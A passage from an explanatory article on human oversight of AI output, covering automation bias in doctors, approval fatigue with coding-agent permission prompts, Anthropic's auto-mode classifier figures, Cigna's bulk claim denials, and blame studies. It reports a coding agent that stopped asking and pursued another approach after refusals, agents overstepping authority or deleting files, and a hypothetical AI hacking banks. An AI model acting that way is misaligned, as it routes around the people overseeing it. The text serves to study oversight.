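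They also concluded that automation bias can affect teams. In one of Skitka's later experiments, 48 pairs of students missed just as many events and followed just as many wrong directives as 48 students working alone. One possible reason, according to Aviation Today, is "social loafing", in which people make less effort when others share the task. This may also happen when they share it with a machine. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This fits the worry that calling an AI a colleague makes people less careful. But the students were asked about the aid's role after the experiment, so some may have described it in a way that excused their own mistakes.

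These explanations have different implications for blame. A doctor who never opened the patient's message failed to do something easy, while a doctor who read it but thought it described a stomach virus, because the draft had suggested one, did the work and reached the wrong conclusion. The two look the same from the outside because both approved the faulty draft.

### Doctors who receive faulty advice

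The best-known medical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

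Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The drop in accuracy may overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because it is measured against accuracy with right suggestions, which presumably helped the radiologists. Without any suggestion, their accuracy might have been somewhat below 80%.

The same problem affects a randomised trial of faulty advice from a language model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors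 into the recommendations for three of the cases.

The doctors with faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap in choosing the right leading diagnosis was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). Time pressure seems unlikely to explain these differences, because the doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case.

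The trial shows that the quality of the AI's advice affects doctors' performance even when they can ignore it, but not how much of the gap between the groups is automation bias. Even if every doctor had recognised the faulty recommendations and diagnosed those cases unaided, the other group would still have scored higher as long as the correct recommendations helped it. A third group with no AI would have separated the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

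Other experiments do include an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that in research on older software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays, wrong prompts led readers to miss cancers they had correctly identified unaided. Bad advice can therefore make people less accurate than they would be alone, though the size of the effect probably depends on the task.

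In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in its "purest form" in only about 7% of cases, and it didn't seem to be the main bias at work. This figure can't be compared with the two-thirds of faulty drafts that Biro's doctors missed, because the pathology researchers counted errors that were unlikely to happen without the system, while Biro and colleagues counted every error that remained in a reply, whatever the reason.

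The pathology researchers also tested time pressure. It didn't make automation bias more frequent, though they caution that they may have had too few cases to detect a change. It did seem to make the resulting errors more severe, because people's answers moved closer to the AI's wrong ones.

Some of the failure to catch errors may have little to do with AI. In a 2021 study by Susanne Gaube and others, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the participants significantly less accurate whichever label it had. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions as public officials would, with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

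One of their experiments did find selective adherence. Participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group the person in the case belonged to, again regardless of who gave the advice. How often an approver disagrees with the AI can therefore be a misleading measure of oversight. An official who rejects 20% of recommendations looks independent, but may be rejecting only those that favour people the official distrusts.

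If people defer to human advice as much as they defer to AI advice, the hospital wouldn't solve its problem by having a junior doctor write the drafts. The problem might be smaller, though, because the junior doctor would write fewer drafts.

### People who reject good advice

Approvers can also be too sceptical. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the doctor saw an AI system's answer with cited medical sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% (95% confidence interval 67.0 to 74.5) to 82.6% (80.0 to 85.2).

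Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. So the doctors failed in a little over a third of each kind of case.

Because the AI was usually right, the doctors rejected its correct answer far more often (61 times) than they gave up their own correct answer for its wrong one (17 times). The counts also imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, and that the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time.

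That would be a poor policy for questions where the AI's errors are dangerous, and the doctors did have some ability to tell good answers from bad. The cited sources seem to have both helped and misled them:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
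| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Most doctors gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Mitchell and colleagues mention research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The dermatologists instead judged what the sources supported, which usually pointed them towards the right answer. But the bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions on which a source appears to support the wrong answer may be harder.

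A trial from 2024 is often cited as evidence that doctors don't make enough use of AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that access to a language model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores as 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources only. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. Some of the doctors with access may never have seen the model's best answer, because they asked it too little or asked the wrong thing, so the scores don't show that they ignored good advice. The hospital's doctor, by contrast, is shown the draft without having to ask for it.

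Newer trials are more favourable to combining doctors with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses over conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion. Doctors and AI together still weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the main meta-analysis, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations fell short mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and they tended to do better than either alone where the humans had been better than the AI.

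Most of those experiments predate the current language models. In a later synthesis, which *AI Consilium* also cites, Wang and colleagues found that doctors who use such models outperform doctors who don't, on average, on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varies with the model, the study design and the type of case, and there is a substantial risk that disappointing results went unpublished.

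Gaube and colleagues distinguish two standards for oversight. They count it as effective at error detection if people identify the AI's failures and decide correctly whether to override it. "Synergy" also requires people to leave good outputs alone, well enough that the human and AI together do better than either could separately. The meta-analysis compares human-AI combinations with the better of the two working alone, so it mostly tests for synergy.

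An approver can catch errors and still make the average result worse. Suppose the hospital's system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 20 are faulty. The doctor catches a third of the faulty ones, about 7, but introduces a mistake into 1% of the 980 good ones, about 10. The hospital ends up with 23 faulty replies instead of 20. That comparison counts all mistakes equally, though, and the review was still worthwhile if the 7 were missed emergencies and the 10 were wrong appointment times.

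As the AI improves, a doctor who overrides it is also less likely to be right. If a system is right 99% of the time on questions where the doctor is right 90% of the time, most of their disagreements will be the doctor's mistakes. A doctor who knows this has good reason to defer to the system when unsure, and will sometimes approve errors that the hospital needed a doctor to catch.

### From planted errors to daily work

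Experiments need frequent errors because they would otherwise take months. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were faulty (22%), as were 12 of Dratsch's last 40 suggestions (30%) and half of the recommendations in one arm of the Pakistani trial. A hospital would presumably withdraw a system that was wrong this often. These studies can show that competent doctors let serious errors through, and the randomised ones can show what difference faulty advice makes, but they can't show how many patients receive a faulty reply.

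The number of faulty replies that reach patients depends on how often the AI's drafts are faulty as well as on how many of the faulty ones doctors catch. If a hospital sends 200 AI-drafted replies a day and doctors catch a third of the faulty drafts, between one and two faulty replies reach patients each day when 1% of the drafts are faulty. About 13 do when 10% are faulty.

The catch rate may also be higher or lower outside the experiment. It could be lower because doctors may read more carefully than usual when they know researchers are watching, and because rare errors may be easier to miss, especially over a long run of approvals. But mistakes in a simulation harm nobody, and the doctors don't know the invented patients, so they may catch more errors in practice. A doctor who has treated a child's diabetes for years would probably not mistake an emergency for a stomach virus.

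The format also differs. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than testing support during a live consultation. Written cases usually include the information a doctor needs, but when a patient's message leaves some out, the right response is to ask the patient for it.

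Hospital records don't suggest that doctors approve AI-drafted replies to patients without checking them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4% in the logs of 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. Changes to the system's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption in early pilots, and reports that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

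In another live study, Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. The extra reading time seems to have gone to the drafts themselves. In the examples given, the doctors kept the AI's pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest.

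This is good evidence against the idea that approvers inevitably stop reading, but it comes from early systems whose drafts people often disliked. Doctors complained that the drafts pushed patients towards appointments and sounded too nice. If a newer system writes drafts that doctors like, doctors may use more of them and question fewer. Low use and frequent editing also don't show that doctors catch errors. The doctors in Biro's study edited some faulty drafts without fixing the errors, and a doctor may discard a draft because it is too long.

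Finding out whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies would require comparing the replies they sent with what the patients needed. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors, and a tool that compares AI-generated replies with real ones. Such a comparison can help show where drafts fall short of what a doctor would write. Measuring how often doctors catch errors would also require knowing which drafts they saw and what they did with each.

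One of the few figures for errors that nobody planted comes from older automation. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity also print an automatic interpretation, which sometimes wrongly reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted these wrong readings in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. That implies clinicians caught around three-quarters of the errors, a much higher share than Biro's doctors caught. One likely reason is that the trace is printed with the interpretation, so a clinician who can read it can see that the machine is wrong, while a doctor looking for a missing line of advice has nothing so direct to check against.

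## When does repeated approval become rubber-stamping?

Most experiments on error-catching test people for a single session, but an approver at work may answer the same kind of request thousands of times. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar requests. It can lead to rubber-stamping, which means approving a request without examining it in a way that could have led to refusal. People can also rubber-stamp from their first day if their employer gives them no time to examine requests.

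### Volume, time pressure and rare faults

Many software developers now use coding agents, which write and run software on the developer's computer and ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

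The interviews suggest several reasons why approval becomes rubber-stamping. One developer said there was no way to go through all the requests, and had stopped worrying about permissions because the requests were so similar. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool. A developer with three hours before a deadline said he wouldn't read anything, and would just test the result and ship it.

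Refusing can also start to seem pointless. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with his refusals.

In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges than at others. That is a sensible way to divide their attention if they can recognise dangerous requests. But these are self-reports, and they aren't entirely consistent. Although 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

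Rare faults weaken review even when the approver isn't tired. Suppose 80% of the hospital's faulty drafts look odd to the doctor, and so do 10% of the sound ones. If 30% of all drafts are faulty, an odd-looking draft is faulty about 77% of the time. If only 1% are faulty, it is faulty about 7% of the time. At that rate, a doctor who approves odd-looking drafts will usually be right, and will learn from experience that they are fine.

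In a 2005 visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people missed 7% of the target objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. So if a hospital improves its drafting system and errors become rarer, the doctors who check the drafts may become less watchful.

### The Claude Code figures

The most detailed figures on repeated approval come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the figure at 97%. Neither post gives the sample or period behind its percentage.

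Both posts promote Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) takes over most of the approvals. The August post announces that auto mode will become the default on most subscription plans. Anthropic therefore had a reason to show that manual approval works badly. This is a reason to look at how the company got its figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

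The August post's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

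Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. The post doesn't specify whether the researchers randomized when each tester met the command. If they didn't, part of the decline may come from an overrepresentation of careless testers among the late prompts, since people who click without reading reach 50 prompts sooner.

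The setting may have affected the result in both directions. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had little to lose by approving, and a developer whose company's database was at stake would probably look harder. But knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual. Salerno and colleagues describe another experiment, by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. So Anthropic's test isn't the only one with a low catch rate.

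A fair comparison between the testers and the classifier also needs the share of harmless commands each refused, because blocking every command would catch all the dangerous ones. The August post doesn't give this share for either. In March, Anthropic had reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 from its own employees' work, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had done more than the user authorised.

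The March post also states more openly who benefits. It describes the classifier as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts altogether, but says switching to it is arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully. The 13.6% figure comes from paid testers clicking through a session, so it shouldn't be used to judge what a careful reviewer can do.

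Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The testers' experiment is better evidence because it tested both modes on the same commands.

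The same users who accept 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, while the user is thinking about the task. But users also normally reject a plan when they want a different one, so many of those rejections may be matters of taste. The 39% rate shows that people who approve almost every command can still say no, but not whether they would notice a dangerous plan.

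Many permission requests no longer reach a person. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The approval rate excludes the requests that users had chosen to stop seeing.

### What an approval rate leaves out

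An approver who can only say yes or no refuses a proposal in two situations. Either the proposal is faulty and the approver catches it, or it is sound and the approver wrongly refuses it. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are faulty, *h* the catch rate, and *f* the share of sound proposals that the approver refuses. The approval rate is then

*A* = 1 − [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Very different reviewers can have the same approval rate. Each of these three sees 1,000 proposals and approves 970:

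| Reviewer | Faulty proposals | Faults refused | Faults approved | Sound proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every fault and never refuses a sound proposal | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches 13.6% of faults and refuses about 2.4% of sound proposals | 50 | 7 | 43 | 23 |
| Refuses 3% of everything at random | 100 | 3 | 97 | 27 |

The first reviewer is perfect and the last doesn't read the proposals, yet a manager who looks only at the approval rate would rate them equally. Anthropic argues that a 97% rate suggests reflexive clicking. Its experiment supports that conclusion, but the rate alone doesn't. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't show that users became more tired between March and August, because perfect reviewers would have produced the same rise if the share of faulty requests had fallen from 7% to 3%.

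When the share of faulty proposals, *p*, is known, the approval rate, *A*, limits the share of faults an approver can have caught, *h*. The faults caught can't outnumber the proposals refused, so *h* can be at most (1 − *A*)/*p*. If 10% of proposals are faulty, someone who approves 97% of all proposals catches at most 30% of the faults. A high approval rate therefore shows that the approver is missing many faults if faults are common, but it is uninformative if nobody has counted them.

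Counting them means checking both the approved and the refused proposals. Suppose the hospital's doctor can only approve or refuse the drafts and has approved 970 out of 1,000. The hospital asks a second doctor to review them all slowly, with the patients' messages and records open. The second doctor finds faults in 43 of the approved drafts and in 7 of the 30 refused ones. So 50 of the 1,000 drafts were faulty (*p* = 5%), the first doctor caught 7 of those 50 (*h* = 14%), and the first doctor wrongly refused 23 of the 950 sound drafts (*f* = 2.4%).

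A random sample from each pile is enough in principle. If a share *a* of the approved proposals and a share *b* of the refused ones turn out to be faulty, then

*p* = *Aa* + (1 − *A*)*b*

*h* = (1 − *A*)*b* / *p*

*f* = (1 − *A*)(1 − *b*) / (1 − *p*)

Patients have the most reason to care about *a*, because it is the share of the replies they receive that are faulty. In the example, it is about 4.4%.

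Such audits need large samples when faults are rare. If 1% of the approved drafts are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Planting known faults measures the catch rate with fewer drafts, but it also makes faults more common, and Wolfe's experiment suggests that people will then catch a larger share of them. An average catch rate can also mislead, because a doctor who catches 11% of faults overall might catch 17% in the first hour and 5% in the last, or might catch misspelled names and miss emergencies.

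Review makes a difference to the extent that *h* is higher than *f*, meaning the approver is more likely to refuse a faulty proposal than a sound one. Approval becomes rubber-stamping when the two are equal, because the doctor's decisions then contain no information about whether a proposal is sound, and the hospital could do as well by refusing proposals at random at the same rate.

Anthropic's testers may have come close to rubber-stamping. After 50 prompts, they refused about 5% of the dangerous commands, while Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that 3% rate, they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. But this is only a guess, because the two groups worked under different conditions.

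### Prompts that hide the fault

A low catch rate doesn't prove that the approver wasn't paying attention. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports in which AI agents had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough to judge by. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

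The uninformative prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in that file. The user would not learn what that code does by reading the prompt more carefully. They would have to open the file, much as the hospital's doctor has to open the patient's message when the screen shows only the draft.

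In the 80 reports of automatic approval, nobody approved the individual action, so there was no rubber-stamping. But Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, because hundreds of prompts per session, many of them impossible to judge, push people to switch the prompts off. Among the reports that make clear whether the user recovered the files, 40% describe harm that was at least partly permanent.

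The reports can't show how often any of this happens. People post about a deleted hard drive but rarely about a bad command they refused, so the collection contains few cases where review worked. Failures in the software that runs the agent's commands and displays the prompts played a part in 218 of the 290 reports, and mistakes by the AI model in 168, so the collection also doesn't suggest that users are mainly to blame.

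### Cigna's bulk denials

An organisation can also build rubber-stamping into a job. The US health insurer Cigna has a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Its software checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the billed treatment necessary. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for refusal, and a medical director, who is one of Cigna's own doctors, approves the refusal to pay by signing it.

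In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team designed the process, said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

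One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, writing that it was medically unnecessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the decision, partly because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

If ProPublica's account is right, fatigue had little to do with the rubber-stamping at Cigna. Even a well-rested doctor can't assess a claim in 1.2 seconds without the patient's file. Calling this "approval fatigue" would suggest a weakness in the doctors, but Cigna designed the process and sent them monthly scorecards on how many cases they had cleared.

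Cigna disputes the account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) then published a statement against "media misrepresentations". In a longer reply, Cigna says that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. It says that it pays 94% of the claims automatically and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match. It adds that doctors can resubmit denied claims with corrected codes, and that the software only matches codes and doesn't use algorithms or artificial intelligence.

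The 94% figure doesn't address the complaint, because it counts claims that the software paid without a medical director. The dispute is about the other 6%. Settling it would require knowing how often medical directors overruled the software and how many of the denials they signed were wrong. Counting successful appeals would greatly underestimate the number of wrong denials, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, according to ProPublica.

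The person who signs PxDx's proposals is in the same position whether or not it counts as AI, because even a simple list can produce proposals faster than people can review them.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed several claims but allowed one for breach of fiduciary duty to proceed. According to the patients, Cigna's policies promise that a medical director will decide whether a treatment is necessary. The court held that Cigna couldn't interpret this to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so it made no finding about how PxDx works. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

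The case is still open. In August 2026, the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) named two remaining plaintiffs and mentioned a trial date of 30 November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

### How approvers lose their skill

Unlike fatigue, losing the skill to judge proposals can't be fixed by a night's rest. Bainbridge described plant operators who had no chance to practice the skills they needed in an emergency. She called it an irony of automation that the machine takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them to handle the failures, which are the hardest part.

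Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents. They cite research that links extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and a reduced ability to recognise abnormalities. They also distinguish losing a skill from never acquiring it. A doctor who wrote replies for twenty years may lose that skill after switching to approving AI drafts, while one who starts out approving drafts may never learn what a good reply contains. Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work. Approving an AI's proposals could plausibly have the same effect, but few studies have tested this directly.

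The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The study included only colonoscopies performed without the AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

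A fall that large in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study can't establish that it did. There was no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so different patients or a heavier workload in the second period could explain some of the change. The study also can't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively when no box appears, and might recover quickly with practice. These doctors were also looking for growths unaided, which is a different task from spotting an AI's mistakes, although the two overlap when the AI misses a growth and the doctor has to find it alone.

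Careless approvals may also affect later versions of the system. If the company trains the next version on the doctor's decisions, each faulty draft the doctor approved without reading counts as an example of a good reply. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop. Salerno and colleagues also caution that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect habit or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat them as a sign of what the user wants.

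Declining skill doesn't have to mean more harm if the AI improves fast enough. Suppose better drafts reduce the faulty share from 5% to 1%, while the doctor's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. Faulty drafts that reach patients fall from 2% of all drafts to 0.8%, although the doctor now stops only 2 faulty drafts in every 1,000 drafts. Suppose a bad update then returns the faulty share to 5%. The doctor is out of practice and still catches only 20% of faulty drafts, so those that reach patients rise to 4% of all drafts, twice the original share. If the doctor never refuses a sound draft, the approval rate only falls from 99.8% to 99%, which the hospital could easily overlook.

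## Whom do people blame, and do approvers feel responsible?

The doctor who sent the harmful reply may get more blame than they deserve, or feel less responsible than they are. Psychologists have studied how responsible people feel when an AI narrows their choices, and whom outsiders blame when something goes wrong. These studies show what people believe about responsibility, and those beliefs can be wrong. They still matter because jurors and managers act on them, and because a doctor who feels they make no difference has less reason to read the next draft.

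### The drone experiment

In *Don't blame me*, Faas and colleagues asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone online. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of the drone flying by itself. Thirty seconds into each video, something went wrong, such as a low battery or strong wind. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

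A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one. In each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left that one available. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so everyone had at least one crash to judge. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". They also rated similar statements about the system and its developer.

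People who had only one action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups (H = 98.87, p < 0.001 for the overall difference). They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ detectably. The one-action group also made more correct decisions in the first nine flights, as expected, because the only button they could press was the correct one. Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two didn't detectably improve accuracy.

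It isn't clear that the missing responsibility went to anybody else. Ratings of the developer stayed about the same in every group. According to the paper's abstract, so did ratings of the AI, but the results include a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But nobody could have saved the drone in the tenth flight, so people with six buttons had no more control over that crash than people with one. The six-button group felt responsible because another button looked as if it might have worked. They may also have been used to crashing drones by choosing badly, while the one-button group had saved nearly all of theirs. Either way, the experiment shows that an apparent choice can be enough to make people feel responsible. A hospital could use this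 to keep doctors feeling responsible for drafts they have no real means of correcting.

Removing options can make a process safer, but it may also remove the responsibility that was one reason for involving a person. In this experiment, no number of options achieved both safety and responsibility, because accuracy improved only when the person had no choice left. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether human oversight should be required when the safest design leaves the human with nothing to contribute.

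The safety half of this dilemma depends on the AI being right. Faas and colleagues simulated an AI that never greyed out the correct action. If a real system greyed it out in 1 flight out of 20, someone with a single button would lose that drone however alert they were. The responsibility half is also less of a problem than it may seem, because people with only one button are right to feel less responsible. They are harmed if their employer blames them anyway and makes them a moral crumple zone.

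The one-button group resembles a doctor who can only send or refuse a draft. Rejecting every action never saved a drone, though, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. Refusing a draft, however, can protect the patient if a nurse then calls, so a doctor with that fallback might feel much more responsible than the drone supervisors did. The experiment didn't test this. Its participants were also amateurs, and no real drone crashed.

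*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, covers motivation. Participants with only one action felt less autonomous than the rest and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six actions. These gaps widened over the ten flights. The session lasted about 40 minutes, whereas an approver may do the job for years. Among participants who had a choice, the share of correct decisions was about five percentage points higher for each extra point on the seven-point autonomy scale. But participants learned after each flight whether they had saved the drone, so doing well may have made them feel autonomous, rather than feeling autonomous making them do well.

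Faas and colleagues also write that employees may manipulate a system's inputs to get back some influence when it leaves them no say. In a case study by Strich and others, this began to happen among some loan officers whose work was mainly to type information into an AI system and pass its decisions on to applicants.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

Non-specialists seem to care less than specialists about the human's exact role in the decision. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a study in which participants read about a hospital's AI triage system that wrongly gave a patient low priority. The patient then died. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

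The first experiment had 260 participants and three versions of the story, with the nurse in the loop, on the loop or out of it. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar in the first two versions. When the nurse was out of the loop, the nurse's rating was more than 1.39 standard deviations lower, and the ratings of the IT staff and the board differed from those in the other versions by more than 0.73. The AI's rating was effectively the same in all three.

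Baum and Laux think the step from in the loop to on the loop is a change of kind, yet it barely changed how much blame these participants assigned. The participants aren't necessarily mistaken, because a nurse who was assigned to watch and could have stopped an error may deserve as much blame as one who authorised it. But a doctor whose hospital replaces approval with a ten-minute veto would have less chance of catching an error and would probably get about as much blame for it.

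In the second experiment, 520 participants read versions that also met or violated Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the conditions were violated. The paper calls this effect pronounced, but the violations explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, after excluding variation explained by the other factors. They made no detectable difference to the nurse's rating, which is harder to defend than the first result. If nobody involved understood what the system could do, the nurse had less chance of foreseeing the error, and on the usual knowledge condition that should at least partly excuse the nurse.

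### The human's goal and the AI's means

Blame is more sensitive to who chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado told participants about someone who uses an AI to make money, which ends with the AI hacking bank accounts. They varied who chose the goal and who chose the means, and then swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Two experiments of about 160 people each produced these average blame ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100:

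| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells the AI to hack banks, and it does. | 87 | 47 |
| A person tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack banks. | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking. | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells a person to hack banks, and the person does. | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells a person to make money, and the person decides to hack banks. | 94 | 26 |

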